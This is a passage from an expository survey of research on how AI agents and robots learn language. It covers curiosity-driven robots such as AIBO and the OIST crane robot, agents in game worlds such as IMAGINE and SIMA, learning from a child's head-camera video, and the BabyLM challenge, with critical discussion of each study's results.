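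The single exposure came after a billion training steps. At roughly 100 steps a lesson, that is millions of lessons in the same naming game. The experiment shows that a network can learn to pick up names quickly, but not that it can do so with as little practice as a child needs. The program also named each object while the agent was looking at it, which avoided the problem that had spoiled AIBO's data when the robot learned without conversation.

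The agent normally needed a small reward for looking at each object. Training discounted future rewards by 5% a step, so a reward 100 steps away counted for 0.6% of its value and gave the agent little reason to explore. Hill and colleagues could drop the small reward if they added a form of curiosity reward, an idea already used in developmental robotics. It rewarded the agent for encountering words and sights unlike those in its memory.

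### An agent that sets its own goals

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, trained an agent called IMAGINE without giving it instructions. They argue that parents seldom teach by giving a command and then a reward, and more often describe what the child has done. IMAGINE moves around a flat playground that holds three objects at a time, drawn from 32 types. It can grasp objects, and it can make animals grow by bringing them food or water and plants grow by bringing them water. After each lesson, a scripted tutor describes what happened, for example "grasp red cat".

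IMAGINE learns from these descriptions to judge whether a sentence fits a scene. It can then choose a sentence as its goal, try to make it true, and reward itself when it judges that it has succeeded. It also makes up new goals by swapping words. Since "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" differ in one word, it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable, so from "grasp green tree" it derives "grow green tree". Fewer than half of the invented goals were possible, and "grow red lamp" is an example of one that was not.

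The researchers held some descriptions back from the tutor and tested the agent on them.

| Network that chooses the actions | With invented goals | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Treats each object separately | 76% | 51% |
| Takes in the whole scene at once | 15% | 17% |

The agent's invented goals had to make some sense, because random strings of words used as goals brought no significant improvement. Sensible goals helped it learn, for example, how to grow plants, though the tutor never mentioned that plants could grow. When asked to grow one, the agent at first brought food or water equally often, as it would for an animal. Once it had set itself this goal, it tended to reward itself only for bringing water, and it gradually brought water more often.

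As the second row of the table shows, inventing goals worked only in a network whose design already divided the world into objects with shared kinds of property. This limits what the results can show about learning from language. The simulator also gave the agent each object's type, colour, size and position directly, and the tutor made sure the objects needed for the chosen goal were there.

An agent that invented goals and had a tutor in a random tenth of its lessons did as well on the held-out descriptions as an agent that had a tutor in every lesson but did not invent goals. The goal-inventing agent did better still when the tutor attended the first tenth of its lessons and then left.

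### Agents that already have their language

The leading agents in virtual worlds no longer learn their language there. Google DeepMind's SIMA, described in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), was one of the last large ones to do so. It aimed to ground language across many 3D worlds, including commercial video games. Its language component was trained from scratch on descriptions of recorded play, so the agent could follow only words that occurred in those descriptions.

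SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, rebuilt the agent around Gemini, a text-trained model that also handles images, and roughly doubled the success rate, to nearly that of experienced human players. SIMA 2 remained weaker at fighting and at gathering resources. Its gameplay training was in English, but it also follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin. Told to go to a house "colored like a ripe tomato", it heads for the red one. Unlike a child, who learns to act before learning to talk, SIMA 2 started with language and then had to learn, first from recorded play and later from rewards, how to turn words into key presses and mouse movements. Gemini models have also taken over the tutor's job. In an unfamiliar world, one sets tasks for SIMA 2 and another scores its attempts.

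By October 2026, an agent no longer needed special training to play Minecraft. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) told four agents only to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents divided the work through the game's chat and wrote 2,783 programs to control their players. They died 605 times and won after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

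*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026), announced that month, generates an interactive world in real time, with sound and physics. SIMA 2 had already practised in worlds made by Genie 4's predecessor. Programmers therefore no longer have to supply every object an agent can meet, although the generating model's training now limits what the worlds can contain.

Some researchers still study how an agent connects symbols to its world. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) describes an agent that learns what individual symbols refer to from a limited set of examples, then works out what combinations of them require. It rewards itself for achieving them, much as IMAGINE did, but its symbols come from a formal language instead of English. In *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*, Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2025) use a language model to interpret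 English instructions, and their agent carries out new ones by combining skills it has already learned. It learned in fewer steps than an agent that could not combine skills, which reached only 80% success in the same number of steps.

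## Robots that learn phrases by prediction and curiosity, 2006 to 2026

IMAGINE, the agent that made up its own goals, rewarded itself for reaching them. Roboticists had tried a similar idea more than ten years earlier at Sony's laboratory in Paris, where Frédéric Kaplan had helped teach AIBO the word "ball". In *Discovering communication*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) asked why children make the effort to communicate. Children may be born with a drive to communicate, or they may do it to get food and comfort. The paper explored a third possibility, that children find communication interesting in the same way as other kinds of play. To see whether this could work, Oudeyer and Kaplan gave a robot no task, and its only reward was one that its own program calculated.

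### The Playground Experiment

The robot was again an AIBO, this time on a baby's play mat. It could turn its head, swing a front leg to hit things, crouch and bite, and make sounds of different pitch and length. Its sensors registered whether an object was in view, in its mouth or swinging in front of it, and the pitch and length of any sound. The mat had an elephant's ear that the robot could bite and a hanging toy that it could hit but not bite. A second AIBO, the "adult", was out of reach. The researchers had programmed the adult to imitate the learner's sounds in a lower voice, but only when the learner was facing it.

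The learner's program contained none of this information, and did not even distinguish sound signals from touch signals. It predicted what the sensors would register after each action and then measured its error. It also sorted similar situations into groups, starting with a single group and splitting any group that had collected enough examples. For each group it calculated the learning progress $L$, the amount by which its average error $\bar e$ had recently fallen:

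$$L=\bar e_{\text{earlier}}-\bar e_{\text{now}}$$

In an invented example, the average error for biting the elephant's ear has fallen from 0.50 to 0.30, while the error for staring at the empty mat has stayed at 0.02 and the error for guessing when a passer-by will make a noise has stayed at 0.90. Biting then scores 0.20. Staring at the mat scores zero because the robot has nothing left to learn about it, and guessing the noise scores zero because the robot cannot learn it. The robot usually chose the action with the highest expected progress, but about a third of the time it acted at random so that it would not get stuck.

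A robot that seeks out its largest prediction errors would keep listening for sounds it can never predict, such as those of passers-by. A robot can instead seek learning progress, choosing the actions for which its predictions are improving fastest. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) compared these strategies in a simulation where some of a robot's sounds had easily predictable effects, some had effects it could learn to predict with practice, and some had effects it could never predict. Over 100 runs, a robot that sought learning progress mastered the learnable part about 2.6 times as fast as one that acted at random. It also did better than one that always chose the action with the largest expected error, which spent much of its time where there was little to learn.

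A session on the play mat lasted about half a day. At first the robot moved at random, mostly facing nothing. Then it practised one kind of action at a time, but on the wrong targets, such as trying to bite the adult or barking at the elephant's ear. Later it chose suitable targets, and often bit the ear and hit the toy. Finally it concentrated on making sounds at the adult and listening to the replies. Nobody had programmed this order or told the robot that the adult was special.

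Oudeyer and Kaplan saw vocal exchange emerge last in most of their runs, but they had not yet gathered statistics on it. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner had gathered statistics for a simpler version with no adult and no sounds. They built a model of the play mat from several thousand recorded actions and simulated 200 runs. All the simulated robots reached a period of repeated successful biting, and 78% reached one of repeated successful hitting. Only 34% went through the whole expected sequence, from just looking around, to badly aimed biting and hitting, to well-aimed biting and hitting.

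The order also depended on the equipment. Oudeyer and Kaplan explain that sounds came last because the robot had to predict a precise pitch and length, while the sensors for biting and swinging registered only yes or no. If the adult had always answered with the same beep, the robot would presumably have lost interest much sooner.

Oudeyer and Kaplan called the result a primitive form of vocal interaction, not linguistic communication, because the sounds had no meaning. They offered the experiment as a way of thinking about children, not a model of them. They suggested that a child might discover conversation because it is a rich source of learning progress, and that parents keep it learnable by simplifying their speech. The experiment makes the first suggestion more plausible, since a general curiosity reward led a robot to a talking partner. It could not test the effect of simplified speech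 because the adult's replies never became more complex.

### Perception as prediction

The robot on the play mat had a curiosity reward but no words. Sugita and Tani's robot had words, but the researchers steered it through every action instead of letting curiosity guide it. Jun Tani later moved to the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), where his group combined words and curiosity in stages, guided by a theory of the brain.

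Predictive coding is the theory that the brain perceives by constantly predicting what the senses will deliver and using the errors to correct its picture of the world. If you lift a milk carton that you wrongly believe is full, your arm shoots up, and you revise your belief about the carton. Active inference extends the idea to movement, which can reduce errors by changing the world to fit the prediction. A person who wants tea predicts the feel of a warm cup in the hand, then makes the movements that bring this about. Both ideas belong to the free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. Scientists disagree about how much of the brain it explains, but a robot builder can use its mathematics without settling that question.

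Tani's group trains its models to lower a quantity called free energy:

$$F=\underbrace{D_{KL}\big[q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big]}_{\text{complexity}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\big[\log p(o\mid z)\big]}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

Here $o$ is the sensor readings, and $z$ is the model's internal representation of the situation that produces them. The model's estimate of $z$ is $p(z)$ before the latest readings arrive and $q(z)$ afterwards. Accuracy is high when the model predicts the readings well. Complexity measures how much the readings changed the estimate.

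Suppose the model gives even odds on whether the object ahead is a pillar or a pole. The robot touches it, and the model now puts the probability of a pillar at 100%. The complexity is $\log_2(1/0.5)$, or 1 bit. If the model had already assigned a pillar a probability of 99%, the complexity would have been $\log_2(1/0.99)$, or about 0.014 bits. Free energy is therefore low when a model predicts well without large revisions. The penalty for revising also makes the model less likely to memorise by forming a new explanation for every moment.

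Two studies by the group applied this to language. Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues (2024), in *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action*, used recorded movements to teach a model phrases about coloured blocks. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, had a simulated robot find out for itself how to carry out commands, driven by a curiosity reward.

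### Forty phrases about blocks

In a 2025 study in *Science Robotics*, Vijayaraghavan and colleagues used a robot arm and five-centimetre cubes in red, green, blue, purple and yellow. The eight actions were "grasp", "move left", "move right", "move front", "move back" and "put on" with a green, blue or yellow base. Combining them with the five cube colours gave forty phrases. The researchers made four vocabularies of different sizes from these phrases. For each vocabulary, they trained three models, each on a different share of it.

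| Vocabulary | Possible phrases | Phrases trained in the three versions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 colours, 8 actions | 40 | 32, 24 or 16 |
| 5 colours, 6 actions | 30 | 24, 18 or 12 |
| 5 colours, 3 actions | 15 | 12, 9 or 6 |
| 3 colours, 3 actions | 9 | 7, 6 or 3 |

One network predicted the camera image, another the arm's joint angles and a third the words. A fourth linked these three, connecting to the word network through a short list of numbers for each sentence, a method Sugita and Tani had used in 2005. To carry out a command, the program treated the sentence as the goal, searched for the internal state whose predictions led to it, and used the predicted joint angles as the plan.

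The training recordings came from the physical arm, but the arm did not carry out the plans in the tests. Instead, the researchers compared the model's predicted movements and pictures with recordings of the right action. The results are therefore about planning, and the arm might still drop the block when following a plan that matches a recording.

The model did well on trained phrases when the blocks were in new positions, whatever the size of its vocabulary. It did better on new phrases when its training had been more varied. When the models had trained on about 80% of the phrases, success on new phrases rose from 57% with the smallest vocabulary to 71% with the largest, according to Tinker and colleagues. Training on 60% was enough for good generalisation with the two larger vocabularies, but training on 40% gave poor results with every vocabulary.

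In most failures, the robot moved competently but used the wrong block, or chose the right block and made the wrong movement. The average error in the joint angles and pictures therefore stayed low even when the robot did not carry out the phrase correctly, so success rates are the better measure. The 57% figure is rough, though, because a model trained on seven of the nine phrases can be tested on only two new ones.

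The way the models arranged phrases internally helps to explain the effect of variety. In models with large vocabularies, the phrases formed nearly the same pattern for every colour. The "put on" phrases lay on one side, the "move" phrases on the other and the "grasp" phrases in between, so similar movements had neighbouring positions. A new phrase could take the position that fit the pattern. In models with small vocabularies, the pattern differed from colour to colour, so there was no reliable pattern to extend to new phrases. Sugita and Tani had found the same kind of grid in a network with nine words.

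The model could also watch an action and infer the phrase for it. Variety helped there too, but the scores were lower than the researchers had expected, perhaps because the real camera pictures were noisy. Removing either the model's attention, which zooms in on part of the picture, or its visual working memory made it worse at new phrases and at familiar phrases with blocks in new positions.

OIST's press release on the study, *New, embodied AI reveals how robots and toddlers learn to understand*, suggests that such a model would learn the word "suffering" with more emotional weight than a text-trained model, because it would learn the word through experience. The experiment does not support this, since the model experienced only an arm moving blocks.

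### A robot that gains from surprise

Tinker and colleagues did not supply any of their robot's movements, whereas Vijayaraghavan and colleagues and the earlier experimenters had supplied them all. The robot exists only in a physics simulator and looks like a small truck crane, with two wheels and a two-jointed arm. It has 16 touch sensors and a camera that records colour and distance at 16 by 16 pixels.

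In each trial the robot faced two objects and received a command of three parts.

| Part of the command | Choices |
|---|---|
| Verb | watch, be near, push forward, push left, push right, touch the top |
| Colour | red, yellow, green, cyan, blue, magenta |
| Shape | cone, dumbbell, hourglass, pillar, pole |

Each verb had an exact definition. "Be near" meant facing the object from less than six metres away, without touching it, for five steps in a row. "Push left" meant moving the object more than 0.2 metres to the robot's left while the robot's wheels were turning slowly, so that it had to use its arm. A trial lasted up to 30 steps and ended early, with a reward, if the robot carried out the command. A tutor program gave the command and described whatever the robot achieved, even if it had done something else. If the robot was told to watch the blue cone but pushed the red pole to the left,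 it would get the words "push left red pole".

The robot's choice of movements followed a second quantity, expected free energy:

$$G=-\underbrace{\eta\,D_{KL}\big[q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big]}_{\text{curiosity}}-\underbrace{r}_{\text{reward}}-\underbrace{\alpha\,\mathcal{H}}_{\text{randomness}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward for carrying out the command, $\mathcal{H}$ measures how varied the robot's movements are, and $\eta$ and $\alpha$ set the weights of curiosity and variety. The first term contains the complexity from $F$ with a minus sign. The part of the system that predicts the world learns to make $F$ small, and so to keep its own revisions small. The part that chooses movements learns to make $G$ small, which it can do by causing large revisions in the first part.

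The two parts therefore work against each other, which drives the exploration. Suppose that the robot knocks over a pillar for the first time and the model revises its estimate by 1 bit, which gives a curiosity reward of $\eta$. The predicting part then trains on the event, and after many repetitions the same fall changes its estimate by only 0.014 bits. The reward for knocking over pillars is now almost zero, so the robot gains more from trying something else. Learning progress in the Playground Experiment also faded as an activity became familiar, but it measured the decrease in prediction error, whereas this reward measures the size of each revision.

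In OIST's press release on the study, *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, Theodore Tinker uses chocolate to explain the conflict. Someone who likes dark chocolate can predict its taste, so buying it again doesn't change their beliefs. Trying white chocolate may be less pleasant, but it satisfies their curiosity and teaches them something about chocolate in general.

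### Sixty commands trained, 120 untrained

Six verbs, six colours and five shapes make 180 possible commands. Tinker and colleagues trained the robot on 60 and tested it on the other 120. They ran ten copies of each version with different random starting points, usually for 60,000 trials. Some copies had no curiosity reward. Others had one for sight, touch and the movement of their own arm, and those with full curiosity also had one for the tutor's descriptions. Success increased with each level of curiosity.

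| Version | Trials | Success on untrained commands |
|---|---|---|
| Full curiosity | 60,000 | 85.1% |
| No curiosity | 60,000 | 41% |
| No curiosity | 120,000 | 80.8% |
| Standard reinforcement learning, six verbs | | Nearly 0% overall |
| Standard reinforcement learning, three verbs | | About 59% |

Curiosity roughly halved the training the robot needed, and the robot without it nearly caught up when trained for twice as long. The study's chart, OIST's *Success rate of robots with and without curiosity* (2026), shows the largest benefit for pushing, which requires the robot to find the right object, reach it and move it in the right direction.

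The last two rows of the table suggest that learning to predict mattered even more than curiosity. The robots in those rows used a standard network that learned from rewards without a model of the world, and with all six verbs it made almost no progress. Hermann and colleagues found much the same in their simulated rooms, where an agent learned nothing until it had extra tasks such as predicting the next image. The standard network was also somewhat smaller than the full model, with 2.9 million adjustable connections compared with 4 million, although Tinker and colleagues chose the size at which it performed best.

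Robots with full curiosity mastered the trained commands well before the untrained ones. They first learned each command as a whole and later recombined the parts, as children seem to do with their earliest verbs.

Tinker and colleagues had also predicted that the robot would learn simple actions before complicated ones. In one version of the paper they counted this as confirmed, because it learned "watch" and "be near" early and "push left" and "touch the top" late. Their later analysis of the curves supports only part of the prediction. Pushing left and right lagged behind, but the robot learned "touch the top" no later than "watch", although it has to get near an object before it can touch it. The lag may be due to how the actions were defined, since a sideways push had to go twice as far as a forward one and required the arm.

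Halfway through training, the robots often knocked objects over when commanded to do something else. "We didn't tell the robot to play around like a child," Tinker says in the release. But the researchers had rewarded the robots for unexpected events, and knocking an object over is a good way to produce one. In the long run, this reward did not distract the robots from the commands.

### Seventeen words, 180 commands

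The robot's vocabulary has 17 words (six verbs, six colours and five shapes, counting "touch the top" as one word), which make $6\times6\times5=180$ commands. As with Sugita and Tani's grid of 36 actions, a learner that knew how the words combine would need only a few examples. It could start from "watch red pillar" and change one word at a time, using five more commands for the verbs, five for the colours and four for the shapes, or 15 in all. The robot had 60, four times this minimum and a third of all 180.

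When Tinker and colleagues reduced the vocabulary to four verbs, four colours and three shapes, still training on a third of the commands, success on untrained commands fell to 29% ("near 25%" in their discussion). They conclude that a larger vocabulary greatly improves generalisation. They also think it now more plausible that the training a learner needs grows with the total number of words rather than the number of possible combinations.

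The comparison is less clear because, when a third of the possible phrases are used for training, each word appears in more trained phrases if the vocabulary is large. Each verb appears in about ten trained commands in the largest vocabulary, compared with about four in the smallest. The table shows the number of trained phrases per word in both of the group's studies, counting each action such as "move left" as one word.

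| Study and vocabulary | Words | Possible phrases | Trained | Trained per word | Success on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, smallest | 6 | 9 | 7 | 1.2 | 57% |
| Blocks, largest | 13 | 40 | 32 | 2.5 | 71% |
| Commands, smallest | 11 | 48 | 16 | 1.5 | 25–29% |
| Commands, largest | 17 | 180 | 60 | 3.5 | 85% |

In each study, the model with more examples per word did better. The poor result with 40% of the block phrases fits this pattern, since 16 phrases for 13 words is 1.2 per word. So the gain might come from the size of the vocabulary, as Tinker and colleagues say, or from more combinations for each word. Training the robot with the large vocabulary on about 25 commands, or 1.5 per word, could separate these explanations. If it still did much better than 29%, vocabulary size itself would matter.

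Either explanation would support the hypothesis about sums. If 3.5 trained commands per word were enough at any scale, a learner with 100 words of each kind would need training on about 1,060 of the million possible commands. Nobody has tested this at a scale close to that, and a child's language contains many words that do not combine so neatly.

Tinker and colleagues also see the 85% as evidence that curiosity-driven learning works better than supervised learning when examples are limited. Their own figures cannot show that, because the block study differed in robot, tasks, sentences and scoring as well as in learning method.

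Tinker and colleagues connect the result to Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which holds that children hear too little speech to work out the grammar of their language without inborn knowledge. But the robot had no grammar to work out, because every command had a verb, a colour and a shape in the same order. Tinker and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model the hierarchical structure of real sentences. The experiment tests how a learner uses known words in new combinations, which is only one part of Chomsky's problem.

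### Two commands with swapped meanings

English-speaking children often say "went" at first, then "goed" once they have learned the past-tense rule, and later "went" again, so their accuracy over time forms a U. To test whether their robot would show a similar pattern, Tinker and colleagues swapped the meanings of two commands. The robot earned its reward for "watch magenta pillar" by being near the green pole, and for "be near green pole" by watching the magenta pillar. All other commands kept their usual meanings.

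Tinker and colleagues found a U-shaped curve in seven of the ten robots in one version of the paper and in nine in a later version. In the earlier version, they also report that success on the same two commands rose steadily in all ten robots trained without the swap. Inside one robot's network, the swapped commands moved during training. Midway through, "watch magenta pillar" was among the other "watch" commands, in line with the general rule. By the end, it was among the "be near" commands, in line with its actual meaning.

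The robots never became reliable at this. They ended up succeeding about half the time on average, with individual robots ranging from 15% to 90%. Children eventually get "went" right almost always, but they also hear it far more often than most regular verbs.

Tinker describes the curve as a complete surprise because the model had no component for handling exceptions. But the paper acknowledges that neural networks trained on English past tenses had produced similar curves since the 1980s. Networks with shared connections tend to produce such curves because learning the rule changes the same connections that hold the exception. The new result shows that this also happens when the learner acts on objects and chooses its own practice.

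### How much the tutor and the simulator help

*Science Advances* published the study in July 2026. Tinker says in the release that the curious robots achieve what looks like a genuine understanding of language in half the usual time. Tani is more cautious and says that "the robots are not thinking like children". He considers their situation very abstract compared with the dense language that surrounds a child.

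The simulator makes the problem easier in several ways. A 256-pixel picture is enough to tell a cone from a dumbbell only because the scene contains just two plain objects. The commands arrive as codes, one for each word, so the robot does not have to find words in a stream of sound, as CELL had to. The simulated robot can also practise far more than a physical one could. If a person spent 30 seconds on each of the 60,000 trials, teaching one physical robot would take 500 hours.

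The scoring was also generous, because a wrong action did not end a trial. A robot that misread the command could try something else in the remaining steps and still succeed. This probably helped most with the easier verbs, since watching an object takes only six steps.

The second object in a trial could have any colour and shape, and the tutor described any goal the robot achieved. A robot could therefore push a cyan cone to the left by accident and receive the sentence "push left cyan cone", even if that sentence was among the 120 it never received as a command. The 85% would then measure how well the robot obeyed commands it had not practised, some of which it had already received as descriptions. That is still an achievement, but a smaller one than obeying completely new sentences. The experimenters who trained IMAGINE avoided this problem by not letting the tutor use some descriptions.

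Most families also have no such tutor. Parents describe what their children are doing, but not every time, not immediately and not always correctly. Tinker and colleagues did not report how well their robot would learn from a tutor who missed half of its successes or named the wrong colour.

They themselves point out that infants spend at least six months moving about and getting to know people before they understand much language, and then start with single words, while the robot received three-part commands from its first trial. The robot also could not ask for help. In future work, they would like a robot that can say "Tell me how to do it" or ask for an easier command, so that the tutor can adjust the lesson. Rosie could already ask its instructor for missing information, but it used a built-in grammar to do so.

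### A kindergarten without language lessons

Some robots now explore real rooms in a similar way. On September 1, 2026, the tactile-sensing company Tashan Technology and the team of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, opened a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing. *‘Robot kindergarten’ opens in Beijing, exploring self-learning beyond human-led training* (Zhang, 2026) describes robots that try movements, bump into walls and adjust. At most other training centres in China, people demonstrate each task or steer the robots by remote control.

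About a dozen robots of different designs attend the Beijing "kindergarten". Before they start, engineers reinforce them against falls and cover them in electronic skin that senses touch. Chen (2026), in *机器人在北京上“幼儿园”*, a Chinese news report, describes a testing area where robots pick up tofu and potato crisps without breaking them, and a learning area filled with soft objects such as ball-pit balls. When the surroundings in the learning area give no immediate feedback, a robot can reward itself for exploring, much as the AIBO did on its play mat. In a third area, robots are meant to learn by watching one another and to carry large objects together without human instructions. The company calls the project exploratory, and neither Chen nor Zhang gives any measurements of what the robots have learned.

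The kindergarten teaches movement and touch. One of its robots says "It hurts!" when someone presses its skin, but neither report describes any lessons in what those words mean.

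## Learners without a body and robots driven by text-trained models

The robots in the Beijing kindergarten have bodies and a sense of touch but get no language lessons. Other researchers instead give a network roughly the words a child hears, sometimes with matching pictures, but no way to act or answer. If the network learns something, moving and talking are evidently not necessary for learning it. Its failures are harder to interpret, because a child differs from it in many ways besides having a body.

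### One child's head camera

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network on what one child saw and heard. The child occasionally wore a head-mounted camera between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of this video, about 1% of the child's waking hours in that period, and extracted 600,000 still frames and the 37,500 transcribed utterances that went with them.

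The training method is contrastive learning. One part of the network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another part turns an utterance into a list of the same length. In each round, the program takes a batch of pictures with their utterances. It adjusts the connections so that each picture's list becomes more like the list of its own utterance and less like the lists of the others. For picture $i$, the quantity to reduce is

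$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between picture $i$ and utterance $j$, and $\tau$ sets how much small differences count. Suppose, with invented numbers and $\tau=0.2$, that a picture of a ball has a similarity of 0.3 to "look at the ball", 0.2 to "time for lunch" and 0.1 to "where's the cat". The right utterance then gets 51% of the total, and $L_i$ is 0.68. If training raises the first similarity to 0.6, the share becomes 82% and $L_i$ falls to 0.20. The same calculation runs the other way, from each utterance to the pictures. Nobody tells the network what "ball" refers to. But the word occurs in many rooms and with many other things in view, and a ball is what those pictures have in common, so this is a gradual form of cross-situational learning.

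In the test, the network received a word and four pictures and had to pick the matching one. One set of pictures came from the child's own video and covered 22 concepts. The other showed single objects on a white background and covered 64 concepts.

| Learner | Child's own video | Objects on white |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| The same, with pictures and utterances paired at random | 26.7% | 25.6% |
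| The same, with an untrained picture part | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| A classifier trained on labelled frames from the video | 81.6% | 90.7% |

A random choice is right 25% of the time, so the second row shows that the network learned from what the child saw and heard together. The network nearly ties with CLIP on one family's home video, where CLIP does poorly, but on clear photographs CLIP is almost perfect and the network is not far above chance. Still, the network beat chance on 58 of the 64 concepts, some of which, such as "kayak", appeared only three times in its training data.

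Vong and colleagues also trained the classifier on only 1% of the labels, and it scored 65.9%, slightly better than the network. From this they estimate that one directly labelled example is worth at least seven ordinary utterances. The estimate gives a rough idea of how much a tutor helps by naming exactly what the learner is looking at, as AIBO's tutor did.

The network attached "hand" to sand because the adults mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand. A tutor, such as a parent, could have corrected this by holding up a hand. The network also learned from still pictures, which probably makes verbs hard to learn, and it went through the same material many times. It received utterances as separate written words, whereas CELL, which faced a much tidier scene, had to find the words in the sound. Vong and colleagues add that the child's own actions and attention had shaped the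 recordings. The network therefore gained something from the child's body.

### From one child to thirty-one

A single child might have been unusually easy to learn from, so Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input*, repeated the work with about 500 hours of video from three children, using software to transcribe the speech. They trained networks of several designs separately on each child's recordings, and all of them learned to match words with things. The design made only a modest difference, while the children's recordings differed in how well the speech matched what was in view.

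According to *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026), Bowers argued in 2025 that networks trained repeatedly on shuffled data support no conclusions about children, who live through their experiences once and in order. The 2026 study trained a network on one child's recordings in a single pass, in chronological order, and the network still learned to match words with things. This answers the objection about order and repetition, but not the one about passivity.

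*Objects Before Words* (2026) addressed the clutter. Its network first picks out candidate objects and tracks them briefly before and after each utterance, in case the named object appears a moment early or late. It scored 2.6 percentage points higher than the 2024 network on a 15-concept version of the test, a small gain given how much help was built in.

A larger study, *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026), was much less encouraging. It used 863 hours of head-camera video from a collection covering 31 children, and first measured how well the speech matched what the camera saw. A model pretrained on web images scored how well each utterance fitted the picture at that moment and how well it fitted randomly chosen pictures. The measure is 0 if the two sets of scores are alike and 1 if they are completely different.

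| Material | Match between words and pictures |
|---|---|
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 |
| Video from adults' head cameras | 0.017 |
| Video from children's head cameras | 0.012 |

By this measure, the speech around a child matches what the child sees barely better than randomly chosen speech does. A web-trained model may judge home video badly, but a second model gave broadly similar results, with 0.059 for the children's video and 0.969 for the photographs. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience using multimodal language models* (2025) had also found that what infants see seldom matches what they hear.

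Lin and colleagues then trained two kinds of network on each sort of material, in similar amounts. Those trained on captioned photographs came close to CLIP, while those trained on the children's video scored near chance. The test's roughly 3,700 questions covered nouns, adjectives and eight grammatical constructions, with rare words as well as common ones. This was much harder than recognising 22 common things in the home where the network had learned them, which is probably why the result differs so much from the 2024 one. Contrastive learning seems able to pick up the most frequent names in one child's surroundings, but it has not yet produced a general vocabulary from the kind of input children get. Lin and colleagues have turned the task into a public challenge in the hope of better methods.

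### A child's amount of text

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, removes the pictures as well. It tests how well a language model can do when trained on roughly as many words as a child hears. The organisers say on the BabyLM website that they want to encourage methods that need far less text than large models now use. Entrants may use at most 100 million words, about what a person has heard by the early teens, or 10 million in a smaller track.

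The best-known test, called BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The cats on the mat sleep" and "The cats on the mat sleeps". A model is right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. In September 2026, *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reported that the best score so far in any of that year's three official languages was 80.75%, for English. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reported that some entries in the 2025 round did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion adjustable connections. They did much worse than people on broader tests of language understanding.

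The 2025 organisers also combined the language tests with measures of how closely a model resembles people, such as whether it assigns low probability to the words that people read slowly. The table compares the best new models on this combined score with the organisers' best baselines, most of which were built on earlier winning designs.

| Track | Best new model | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 million words | 39.0 | 43.5 |
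| Up to 10 million words | 42.3 | 37.4 |
| With a larger model as teacher | 37.6 | 37.3 |
| With pictures | 19.9 | 31.1 |

Ordering the training text was again the most popular idea in 2025, but the best entries changed the network's design or its training objective. Entrants have sorted texts by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and complexity of grammar. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) includes an order loosely modelled on growing up, which starts with speech to children, moves on to conversation and film dialogue, and ends with simple encyclopedia articles and books. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews this work and finds no consistent gain from orders that people devise. Learning does change substantially when a program chooses texts by their effect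 on the model's predictions, but children may never encounter language in such an order.

This seems to conflict with the results from the simulated rooms, where agents failed to learn some tasks unless they had easier lessons first. The likely reason is how often each learner gets feedback. An agent earns no reward until it reaches the right object, so it needs a lesson easy enough to succeed at by accident. A language model gets feedback on every word it predicts, even in a difficult text.

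Bazin and colleagues also question how childlike the exercise is. Only about a tenth of the text used to train the winning 2024 model was speech to children, and the winner on language tests in the smaller 2025 track used none. Entrants may also train on their text up to ten times, so 100 million words can provide up to a billion words of practice. Child-directed speech may also matter less than hoped. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and Matusevych (2026) disrupted the sentence structure in their training texts and measured how well models still learned verbs. This affected models trained on speech to children less than models trained on writing, but the same was true of models trained on conversation between adults, so the advantage may come from spoken language in general.

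### A teacher for the small model

In 2025 the challenge added an interaction track, where a larger text-trained model could act as tutor. In the organisers' baseline, the small model received the first part of a text and continued it, and the larger one rewrote the continuation to make it more grammatical, coherent and relevant. The small model then trained on the corrected version and learned to prefer it to its own. In the winning entry, described in *Once Upon a Time* (2025), the small model completed a story, the larger one scored it for coherence, readability and creativity, and the small model learned from the scores by reinforcement. This entry beat the baseline by 0.3 points, but both did worse than the best models that only read text.

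The BabyLM organisers dropped the separate track for 2026. They explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) that it had attracted too few entries and that none had beaten the models in the main text-only track. Entrants may still use a teacher, within the same word limits.

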